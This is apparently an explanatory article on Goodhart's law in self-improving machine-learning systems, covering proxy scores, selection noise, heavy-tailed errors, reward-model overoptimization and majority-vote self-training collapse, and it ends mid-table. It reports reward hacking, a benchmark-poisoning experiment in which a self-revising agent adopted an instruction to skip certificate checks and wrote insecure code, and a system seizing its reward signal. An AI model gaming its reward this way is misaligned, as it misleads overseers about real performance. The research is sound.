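# Goodhart's law in self-improving machine-learning systems

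## What a self-improving system optimizes, and what it is meant to achieve

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes it. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to systems that train against a numerical score, and self-improving systems rely on such a score more heavily than most. A self-improving system changes its own weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), training data or code. The score determines which changes it keeps, and usually nobody reviews each one.

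*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a continuous process that runs without people labelling or correcting outputs along the way, and in which the outputs of one round become material for the next. The process may use outside components, such as a teacher model or an automatic verifier (a program or model that judges whether an output is correct). Repeated rounds make up a self-improvement loop.

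The true objective, V, is what the designers want the system to improve, such as the share of mathematics problems it solves correctly. The proxy, U, is the measurable score that the loop optimizes instead. Designers use U because V is often difficult or impossible to compute. For example, nobody has the answers to new problems. When a system raises U in a way that leaves V unchanged or lowers it, researchers call this reward hacking.

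### One round of the loop

A round has four steps. The system generates candidates, which may be answers to problems or changes to its own code. A scorer gives each candidate a score, a rule selects candidates by score, and the system updates itself with the selected ones. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divide the round slightly differently, into diagnosing a weakness, proposing changes, evaluating them and implementing the accepted ones, which suits agents that edit software. In both versions, the system uses U to score its candidates, and the update builds any errors in U into the system.

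Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output y. These probabilities, written π(y|x), are the model's policy. Sampling means drawing an output at random according to these probabilities, so sampling sixteen times from the same prompt can produce several different answers. A reward is a number assigned to an output, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a set of example texts, to make similar texts more probable.

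All of this moves the policy away from where it started. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far. For a trained policy π and a reference policy π₀, usually the model before training, the definition is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words, it averages the logarithm of how much more probable an output has become, over the outputs that the trained model now produces. It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere. If a model used to give each of two answers half the time and after training gives one of them 90 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Many training methods subtract a multiple of it from the reward and maximize the average of U minus β · KL, where the constant β sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

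### Three kinds of loop

Some systems run reinforcement learning on an intrinsic reward, which the training program computes only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. A ground-truth reward, by contrast, needs a trusted reference answer. A simple intrinsic reward is the majority vote. The model samples, say, sixteen answers to a problem, and each sample that matches the most frequent answer gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. Suppose nine samples give 15, five give 12 and two give 10, and the correct answer is 12. The average reward is 9/16. A common form of the update weights each sample by its reward minus that average, so each of the nine samples that gave 15 gets a weight of +7/16, and each of the other seven, including the five correct ones, gets −9/16. On this problem the step raises U, the model's agreement with itself, and lowers V, its accuracy. When the majority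 is right, the same step raises both. The balance between these two kinds of problem can change during training, and agreement can then rise while accuracy falls.

A system can also fine-tune on its own selected outputs. It writes several solutions to each of many problems, and a filter uses a verifier or score to decide which ones enter the training data. The model then trains on those solutions as if a competent person had written them. Here, U is the rate at which outputs pass the filter. Because the model trains on the full text of each solution, it can learn a false step in the middle of a solution whose final answer is correct.

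An agent is a language model with tools and standing instructions that let it carry out multi-step tasks. Agents that rewrite their own code or prompts often leave the model's weights unchanged. Pu and colleagues consider a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. In the simplest version, the agent rewrites its own prompt to require tests before submission, tries the new prompt on reserved coding tasks, and keeps it if the results hold up. The check that accepts or rejects such a change is called a gate. In a more ambitious version, the agent changes the rule that picks its training examples so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. It can go further and change the procedure it uses to revise such rules, and Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that do this.

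SICA, a coding agent that Robeyns and colleagues built in 2025, made fifteen edits to its own code, prompts and tools. Its score on fifty tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 17 percent to a peak of 53 percent. That is a large gain in U, the benchmark score, but V would be how well the agent programs on tasks outside that set. Pu and colleagues point out that the experiment also had no comparison run in which the editing procedure stayed the same, so it does not show whether the agent became any better at improving itself.

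### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to target the money supply. Each country picked the monetary aggregate (a particular way of counting money) that had moved most steadily with nominal incomes. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned repost of a first-person account evidently written by Goodhart, the breakdown remarkably looked worst for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets.

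At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on it "for control purposes". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his paper on British monetary management, printed in 1976, as the first reference to the law. The reposted account describes the line as "humorous" and "throwaway", based on limited observation and no deeper theory. It also mentions that authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, and may ignore it when they see others gaming the figures. In a loop where one model both answers and grades, gaming can also go unchecked without anybody having a motive to ignore it.

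The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, which its publisher later put online as *‘Improving ratings’* (2009). The glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, connects the sentence with examination performance, and McIntyre (2000) traces it to a 1996 essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin. Strathern's wording is broader than Goodhart's and, read literally, too strong, because many imperfect measures remain useful as targets. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes formal work that tries to distinguish proxies that help the intended goal when optimized from those that harm it.

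Goodhart later applied his law to machine learning in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated data and publishes it, after which people alter their own data to get a better prediction, as loan applicants might do with a credit score. If the cost of altering a variable grows with the square of the alteration, each person inflates each variable in proportion to its weight in the formula, and the prediction is too high by the sum of the squared weights divided by the cost parameter. The statistician, who knows the costs, can subtract that amount in advance. This case is unusually simple because the source and size of the manipulation are known. In a self-improvement loop, the system's own updates, rather than applicants, change the scorer's inputs, and they can do so in several ways.

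### Four forms of failure

Scott Garrabrant proposed dividing Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant developed the division further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They use G for the goal and M for the metric, where this report uses V and U. The height and umbrella examples come from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). The cobra example comes from Manheim and Garrabrant, who note that the story may be a legend.

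- *Regressional.* A proxy is the goal plus some error, U = V + X, so whoever picks the highest U also picks a lucky X. A basketball coach who drafts players by height alone will, on average, be disappointed in how they play.
- *Extremal.* Optimization carries U far outside the range in which anyone saw it agree with V, and out there the relationship can be quite different. A taste for sugar led people to nourishing food while sugar was scarce, and makes them ill where it is plentiful.
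- *Causal.* U and V occur together, but not because U produces V, so raising U by some other route leaves V where it was. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
- *Adversarial.* An agent with goals of its own finds out what the measure is and arranges for U to be high. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe selection as keeping every state whose metric reaches some threshold c, which is how a filter on training data works. In their account, such selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law, but the causal form needs an intervention, which changes the system rather than only choosing among its states. A self-improvement loop does both, because it selects among outputs and then alters the model that produces them.

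The four forms of Goodhart's law are hard to keep apart in practice. Manheim and Garrabrant say that they often occur together, and that an adversary can work through any of the other three. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a system that seizes control of its own reward signal. This can be called extremal, since only the highest-scoring actions tamper with the signal, or causal, since the tampering breaks the link between the signal and what it stood for. They allow that it may be a fifth type. The majority vote is also hard to classify. A model that has come to give the same wrong answer every time has pushed agreement beyond the range where it went with being right, which is extremal, and has raised agreement by means other than being right, which is causal.

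Naming the form of Goodhart's law at work in a system is a diagnosis that people can dispute, and it matters because the remedies differ. A statistical correction for noise can remove the predictable shortfall of the regressional form, but it doesn't help when the proxy lacks a causal link to the goal. Demski and Garrabrant add that the forms tend to appear as optimization increases, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A system that looks sound under weak optimization may have shown only the mildest form.

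### What repetition adds

Goodhart's law applies even to a single act of optimization, such as choosing the best of a hundred job applicants by a test. A self-improvement loop applies the same score repeatedly. Suppose each round keeps the half of the outputs that score higher on U, and fine-tuning reproduces that half exactly. After ten rounds, the model produces only what used to be the top 1/1024 of its outputs, even though each round discards only half. Each round adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to the KL divergence from the original model, for a total of about 6.9.

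The scorer therefore stays the same while the outputs it scores change. If the designers checked at the start that U agreed with V, they did so on the original model's outputs. In the tenth round, after nine halvings, the scorer is scoring the kind of outputs that made up only about 1/512 of the original ones, so the early check provides little evidence that U and V agree on them.

A system may also score itself, but the test then loses the independence that makes it useful. A model that misunderstands a problem when answering it is likely to misunderstand it when grading the answer. Pu and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues (2026) in which model-written code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse. They also cite work by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which a model that sets tasks and a model that solves them increasingly agreed on wrong answers. In MASS, a system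 described by Lee and colleagues (2026), the updated model serves as executor, optimizer and evaluator, so an update can change the standard for judging performance as well as the performance itself.

Errors that the filter misses enter the next training set, where they can reverse an earlier improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of a model's answers are correct, 30 percent contain errors that the filter always catches, and 10 percent contain errors that it never catches. Suppose also that the filter rejects one correct answer in twenty, and that fine-tuning reproduces the kept answers exactly. After one round, V, the share of correct answers, rises from 60 to 85 percent. From then on the filter removes only correct answers, so V falls, reaching 78 percent after ten rounds. U, the share of answers the filter accepts, rises from 67 percent to just under 96 after the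 first round and just over 96 after the tenth, so a designer who watched only U would see nothing wrong. If the process continued indefinitely, U would approach 100 percent and V would approach zero, though real fine-tuning copies its data less faithfully than this example assumes.

Agents that edit themselves can inherit errors in the same way. In the Hyperagents system, one agent revises both its own revision procedure and a second agent that does the tasks. Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026), who planted tasks with self-signed security certificates in the system's benchmark. In response, the revising agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks that were not part of the poisoning. They still did so after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

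## Regressional failure: picking the candidate with the luckiest score

Regressional failure needs only a noisy score and a choice between candidates. Suppose that the scorer reports U = V + X, where the error X is independent of the true value V, and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. V and X then have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any score:

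E[V | U] = U/2,

where E[V | U] means the average true value of candidates with score U. If the true values have variance σ_V² and the errors σ_X², the fraction ½ becomes σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

In best-of-n selection, a system generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The score U has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected score is about 3.55, and its expected true value is half of that, about 1.77. With ten candidates, the expected score is 2.18 and the expected true value is 1.09. With a thousand, they are 4.58 and 2.29. Adding candidates keeps raising the winner's expected true value, but it also increases the amount by which the score overstates that value. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be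 whoever overestimated the prize the most.

Best-of-n selection moves the policy only a limited distance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original one, or about 3.6 for n = 100.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional form unavoidable, because any inexact metric must part from the goal in the tail. That is slightly too strong. Wahi gives the simplest exception, a scorer that adds the same constant to every true value. Every score is wrong, yet the ranking is exactly right, and best-of-n picks the truly best candidate. Only errors that differ between candidates can mislead a selection. (A constant offset can still mislead someone who compares the score with a fixed bar, such as a minimum accuracy for release.)

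### The winner's curse in accepted updates

In a self-improvement loop, the candidates are often variants of one agent, and the score is accuracy on a benchmark. Suppose a system tests 20 variants on 500 questions, and every variant would get 60 percent right in the long run. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears about 4 points better than it is. The loop records an improvement from 60 to 64 percent even though the agent's long-run accuracy is still 60 percent.

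The 4-point figure assumes that the variants' errors are independent. Variants of one agent usually fail on many of the same questions, and luck that they all share doesn't affect which one wins. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's lucky lead over the average variant shrinks to about 2 points.

Small benchmarks make the effect much larger. SICA's scores are based on fifty tasks. With that many tasks, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, and the best of fifteen equally good versions with independent errors would score about 12 points above its true level. Luck of that size cannot explain SICA's 36-point rise, but it is a reason to expect its top-scoring version to score below 53 percent on new tasks.

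If each round draws fresh questions, the lucky winner enters the next round as the incumbent and averages 60 percent again. The loop may still accept useless or slightly harmful changes, and each winning score still overstates the candidate's accuracy, but the overstatement does not build up over rounds.

If each round reuses the same 500 questions, lucky answers carry over from one round to the next. In an invented example, every new variant copies the incumbent's answers on four fifths of the questions and answers the rest again, with a 60 percent chance of being right on each. The best of 20 variants gains about 2.5 points by luck in the first round. The next generation inherits four fifths of that gain, and its best variant adds about 2.5 points more. After ten rounds the benchmark score is roughly 71 percent, while accuracy on new questions is still 60 percent.

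### A method for reused benchmarks

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this last problem adaptive dependence. Later candidates are built from earlier results on the same questions, so they are not independent of the test. Ordinary corrections for multiple testing do not cover this. The Bonferroni correction, for instance, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. That accounts for picking the best of several candidates and for testing over many rounds, but it assumes that nobody used the test data to design the candidates.

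The REUSE method compares each candidate with the current system on the same questions and counts only those on which exactly one of the two succeeds. A candidate that is no better than the current system has at most a one-half chance of winning each of these, so it would win 60 or more out of 100 at most about 3% of the time. REUSE promotes a candidate only if its result would be sufficiently improbable for a candidate that is no better. It shows the proposer (the model that suggests changes) which candidate was promoted, if any, but no scores.

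The restriction on feedback is what makes the statistics work. The proposer can learn about the questions only through the list of past decisions. Before round t, there are C(t−1, p) · K^p possible lists containing p promotions, where K is the number of candidates per round and C(t−1, p) counts the ways to choose the p rounds. For any one list, the proposer's next candidates do not otherwise depend on the questions, so an ordinary test is valid. REUSE therefore budgets for all the lists at once. If α is the permitted chance of even one false promotion in the whole run, each comparison gets

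δ = α / [ t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) ].

The system can use half of δ for the promotion test and half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. The sum of these bounds over all promotions is a certified minimum for the total gain.

With α at 5 percent and eight candidates per round, δ falls from about 0.0016 in round 1 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in round 100 after three promotions. The smallest gain the test reliably detects is roughly √(2d · ln(2/δ) / n), where d is the share of the n questions on which the two systems differ. For d = 10 percent and n = 2,000, that is 2.7 points in round 1 and 6 points in round 100, so REUSE will miss many small improvements in later rounds.

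The guarantee assumes that the evaluation questions are a random sample, independent of everything that shaped the search at the start. A public benchmark may violate this assumption if its questions were in the proposer's training data. The guarantee also assumes that the proposer receives no information about the questions except the promotion decisions.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest cover. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes per round to a conventional machine-learning program, for 200 rounds and 30 runs. The researchers estimated true improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples that no method could use, and counted a promotion as false if this estimate was zero or negative. The table gives the results for 2,000 evaluation examples, with results for 10,000 in brackets.

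| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions, all 30 runs | Final true gain, points | Overstatement of the final gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the largest positive gain | 13.0 (14.2) | 75 (71) | 7.04 (7.19) | 0.43 (0.15) |
| Test each candidate at 5 percent | 6.4 (8.1) | 4 (3) | 6.45 (7.23) | 0.31 (0.10) |
| Bonferroni: 5 percent shared among 1,600 tests | 1.3 (6.5) | 0 (0) | 2.35 (6.90) | 0.21 (0.10) |
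| REUSE | 3.2 (5.9) | 0 (0) | 7.02 (7.19) | 0.05 (0.06) |

With the smaller evaluation set, nearly one in five promotions under the careless rule was false, while REUSE made no false promotions. But the careless rule still produced an equally good system, because real improvements were available and outweighed the little harm its useless changes did. In this task, then, the winner's curse distorted the record of which changes helped much more than it affected the quality of the final system.

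The experiment is also weak evidence that adaptive dependence did damage, because the Bonferroni rule ignores that dependence and had no false promotions either. REUSE's large advantage over Bonferroni with 2,000 examples may come partly from timing, since at α = 5 percent REUSE's round-1 test is 25 times more lenient than Bonferroni's. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that studies of reused benchmarks often find less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Their test covers a single classification task with a fairly weak proposer. A stronger proposer that sees detailed results could probably exploit the questions faster.

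### When the error has a heavy tail

So far the errors have followed a normal distribution, in which very large errors are rare. But some scorers are nearly right about almost every candidate and wildly wrong about a few. The effect on selection depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how fast the probability of an error above x falls as x grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Power laws, in which it falls like 1/x³ for example, are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

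In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) assume that X is independent of V and study how the correlation between U and V among the top-scoring candidates changes as selection becomes stricter. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation goes to zero, so that further optimization is useless, and strong when it becomes negative, so that further optimization does harm.

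With normal errors the law is very weak. In the example at the start of this section, the correlation between U and V falls from 0.71 over all candidates to about 0.30 within the top 1 percent, but the average true value keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average true value levels off at a certain threshold. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that once an error has passed some level, the expected excess over that level is always the same, so above the threshold a higher score gives no further information about V.

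A power-law error on the same bounded V is worse. As the threshold rises, the average true value rises at first, then eventually falls back to where it would be with no selection. This happens because power-law errors that exceed a large threshold do so by an average amount proportional to that threshold. If the error's density falls like x^(−3.5), an error above x exceeds it by x/1.5 on average. Suppose candidates need a score of at least U = 10 to pass. A candidate with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and its score averages 16.7 if it passes. A candidate with V = 1 needs an error of only 9, and its score averages 16 if it passes, so among candidates that pass, the worse one scores higher on average.

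For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb: if the proxy U and the goal V have correlation ρ, it may be counterproductive to keep a fraction of the candidates smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping the top 14 percent but not the top 1 percent, which would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is more a warning than a law, because when V also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. If the error has the thinner tail, U remains an excellent guide to V. Even if the error has the thicker tail, the harm can begin only under much stronger selection than the rule suggests.

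*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result about keeping only candidates with U above a threshold. Suppose the error X and V are independent, V has a finite mean, and X has a heavy tail that meets a mild extra regularity condition and is sufficiently heavier than V's. Then, as the threshold rises, the average V of the selected candidates approaches the average over all candidates. If X's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected candidates grows without bound.

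All of this assumes that the scorer's error is independent of V, which is doubtful. The error often depends on V, since a grader may find a confused answer harder to judge than a clear one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but has a thicker tail where V is worse. As selection on U becomes stricter, the V of the selected candidates then falls towards minus infinity.

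Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence in two worked cases, though not in general. In one, V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is greater than b. Among candidates with U above a high threshold m, the average V is then approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This grows with m for any covariance, while the correlation between U and V within the selected group goes to zero. They call this combination benign. Without the condition a > b, V can fall as U rises. For example, when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −¼. Such a proxy, though, would have been negatively correlated with the goal from the start.

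Their other case pairs an exponentially distributed V with a power-law error, constructed so that low values of V tend to come with large errors. Selecting for high U drives V to zero, its minimum. V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent cases would suggest. The example is artificial, but it shows that the thickness of the tail alone does not determine the outcome.

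These papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the law strong only if V goes to its minimum, and weak if V stays below some level short of its maximum. For a bounded goal with an independent power-law error, the law is therefore strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Designers use the penalty β · KL on the theory that the scorer is reliable for policies close to the original. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the scores of the original model's outputs are heavy-tailed. In that case, for any target score, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, there is a policy whose average score exceeds the target and whose KL divergence from the original stays within the limit.

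The construction raises the combined probability of all outputs scoring above some large t to 10/t. Since each scores more than t, they contribute at least 10 to the average score. The KL divergence is about (10/t) · ln[(10/t) / P(U > t)], where P(U > t) is the outputs' original combined probability. If P(U > t) = 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.02 at t = 10,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, P(U > t) = e^(−t), the logarithm grows almost as fast as t, and the divergence approaches 10. The penalty works in the exponential case because very high scores are so rare that raising their probability to 10/t requires a large divergence.

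If V is light-tailed, a policy that stays very close to the original model has almost the same average V. The very high average score therefore consists of error, and the policy is no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The argument holds even if V and X are dependent, though for language models it requires the reward to depend only on the finished text. But they also prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the best policy under the penalty reaches an arbitrarily high V as β goes to zero.

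The proof shows that bad policies with a tiny KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models (models trained to predict human ratings) and mostly found distributions close to normal. An automated search for high-scoring text did not find a way to raise the average reward much with little KL divergence. A policy that produced the search's best text 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 units and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it does not rule out a heavy tail at higher scores.

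A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in this sense. The majority-vote reward is 0 or 1, and benchmark accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so loops that optimize those scores are not at risk of it. The risk is more serious for unbounded scores, such as trading profit or the factor by which an agent speeds up a program. Clipping such scores is not always safe. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid huge losses.

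Reward models with light-tailed scores can also show over-optimization, in which V falls as U rises. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the error and the true value are dependent. In their example, V is standard normal and the error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every V, but almost all very high scores come from candidates in that middle band, so strict selection cannot raise the average V much above 1.

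### Shrinking scores and retesting winners

Shrinkage is one of two good remedies when the error is ordinary noise. It pulls each score towards the average of all candidates, by the fraction derived at the start of this section. In the example of 20 variants and 500 questions, sampling alone produces a variance of about 4.8 squared points. If the variance of the observed scores is also about 4.8, there is no sign of real differences, and the best estimate for every variant is the common average. If the observed variance is 9.6, half of it probably comes from real differences, and a variant that scores 6 points above the average is probably about 3 points better than average.

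Shrinking scores toward the average can change the ranking if some candidates had shorter tests, but not if all the tests were equally noisy. Suppose true accuracies average 60 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points. A score of 70 percent on 50 questions shrinks to about 61.6 percent, and a score of 66 percent on 500 questions shrinks to about 63.9, so the variant with the lower score is the better choice. But shrinking by a fixed fraction is wrong when errors are heavy-tailed. Under the assumptions of Kwa and colleagues' selection result, an extreme score should shrink almost all the way back to the average, because it is more likely to come from error than from high true accuracy.

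Retesting makes fewer assumptions. The loop picks a winner on one set of questions and measures it on another. The winner's earlier luck has no connection with the new questions, so the second score is right on average. Rerunning the winner on the old questions would preserve whatever advantage it had from those particular questions. Confirming a small gain takes many new questions. If two versions differ on 10 percent of questions, it takes about 4,000 fresh ones for a 1-point improvement to be twice its standard error. If the loop then chooses among several finalists by their second scores, a smaller winner's curse returns, so designers keep a held-out test that plays no part in selection.

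Neither remedy corrects an error that the scorer repeats. A grader that overrates long answers will overrate them on the fresh questions too, so a candidate that won only because its answers were long will also win the retest.

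## Extremal failure: rewarding consistency until accuracy falls

Extremal failure happens when optimization moves a system to outputs so unusual that the relationship between U and V weakens, disappears or reverses. This change is hard to predict from measurements on ordinary outputs.

Answer length is a simple example. If people tend to prefer the longer of two short answers, a scorer fitted to their choices will score longer answers higher. It will keep doing so even for ten-page answers, which none of those people saw and few would want.

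### Over-optimizing a learned reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports how V changes as a language model is optimized against such a scorer. The proxy was a reward model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring V directly would have required a very large number of human comparisons, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold model's score as V.

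The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and set the initial model's gold score to 0. The gold score R then follows one of two curves:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Under best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. In both cases it continues to fall from there. (The second formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

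Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several on their data, which makes the good fit less impressive. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed noise would only slow the rise of the gold score, so the fall needs another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure, in which the optimized answers leave the range the proxy was trained on. They did not test this explanation separately, and they acknowledge that a different kind of noise could also produce a fall. The extremal explanation does fit their finding that β shrank steadily as the proxy models got larger.

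The larger language model did not over-optimize faster: the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 1.2 billion parameters as with 6 billion. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence and worked about as well as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also predicted the effect of collecting new gold comparisons along the way and retraining the proxy. If k proxies each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score is higher by β · d · ln k. The gain comes from gold comparisons of the new, unusual answers. A majority-vote loop also keeps updating its scorer, but it uses only the model's own answers.

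### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The best documented case of a loop that optimizes agreement is Self-Rewarded Training, the method introduced in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025). Each step works as follows.

1. The program draws 16 problems from the training set, and the current model writes 32 solutions to each.
2. The program reads the final answer from each solution and finds the most frequent one. Solutions without a readable answer do not count in the vote, and the program drops a problem if none of its 32 solutions has one.
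3. Each solution gets the majority-vote reward of 1 or 0, minus a KL penalty with β = 0.001.
4. The program updates the model once, weighting each solution by its reward minus the average reward of the other 31.

Leaving the penalty aside, if all 32 solutions agree, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the same problem comes up again, the updated model produces a new vote.

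The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model specialized for mathematics, and three training sets. MATH has 12,000 competition problems of varying difficulty, the second set has 919 problems from past years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and DAPO is a harder collection of 17,398 problems. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model on each set with a ground-truth reward. They measured V as average accuracy on three tests that were not in the training data: the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME, and a set from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

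Early in training, accuracy rose about as fast with the majority-vote reward as with a reward based on correct answers. On MATH and AIME, the two methods reached about the same peak. On DAPO, the majority-vote run reached about 75 percent of the ground-truth run's final accuracy. In all three cases, the majority-vote run's best score was roughly double the untrained model's, even though the method never uses correct answers.

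On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the ground-truth run kept improving slowly. At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the decline began when the model had seen about half of the problems. As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward jumped towards its maximum and the KL divergence from the original model rose steeply.

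After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few unrelated fragments of text and the answer 1. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. The correct answer is 8. The untrained model began a sensible derivation, but the trained model wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. This late stage, with the reward near its maximum and accuracy far below its peak, is policy collapse. Shafayat and colleagues, like later researchers, call it "model collapse", but that name more often refers to the damage from training successive models on the unfiltered output of earlier ones.

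### Why a constant answer earns the maximum reward

Among any 32 solutions to a problem, the correct ones cannot outnumber those that give the majority answer. Agreement is therefore at least as high as accuracy on the same problems. If 40 percent of a model's solutions match the majority answer, at most 40 percent can be correct, and accuracy can rise above that only if agreement does too. But high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy. A model with perfect agreement gets an average reward of 1 whether it solves every problem, repeats a different wrong answer for each one, or answers "1" to all of them.

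Shafayat and colleagues argue that training will tend towards the constant answer when that is easier to learn than mathematics. It probably is, because a model that always answers 1 can ignore the problem, and this one change in behaviour raises agreement on thousands of problems. On hard problems, a common guess can also win the vote with little support, since four or five matches among 32 solutions may be enough when the other answers are scattered. This would help explain why collapse came sooner on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems, although nobody has traced how the answer 1 became dominant.

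The reward depends only on the final answer, which explains the strange text before it. Once the model gives the same answer whatever it has written, a coherent derivation earns no more reward than fragments. The KL penalty favours the original model's way of writing, but at β = 0.001 it is very weak. An increase of 0.1 in the average reward offsets the penalty for 100 units of KL divergence, whereas picking the best of 60,000 answers in Gao and colleagues' experiment moved the policy only about 10 units from the original model.

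The collapsed state is also stable. When all 32 answers agree, their rewards are equal and the weights computed from them are zero, so only the weak penalty still pulls the model back.

The other runs mostly support this account. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes (over 1,500 steps). The AIME run showed no collapse in ten passes, but it may have been too short to reveal one. With only 919 problems, ten passes took about 575 steps, and the DAPO run was still near its peak at that point. Shafayat and colleagues repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model with different initial training. Its accuracy collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH, and its results on AIME were mixed.

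### Five intrinsic rewards and three ways to fail

Majority voting is one of several ways to reward a model for being sure of itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares it with four other intrinsic rewards, which use the probabilities that a model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general-purpose language model, on DAPO, tuning the settings separately for each reward.

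| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most frequent one | Gradual decline |
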